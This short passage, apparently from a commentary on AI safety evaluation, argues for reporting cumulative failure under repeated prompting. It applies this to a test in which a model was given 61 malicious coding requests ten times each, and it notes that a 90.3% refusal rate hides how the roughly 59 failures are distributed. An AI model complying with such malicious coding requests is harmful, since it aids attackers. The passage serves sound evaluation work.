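Nguyen and colleagues argue that testers should report cumulative failure under repeated interaction instead of relying on single answers. Anthropic already has the data to do this for one of its tests, in which it gave the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. It published an average refusal rate of 90.3%, which means about 59 failures in 610 runs. Those failures could all have come from six requests or been spread over 59 of the 61.
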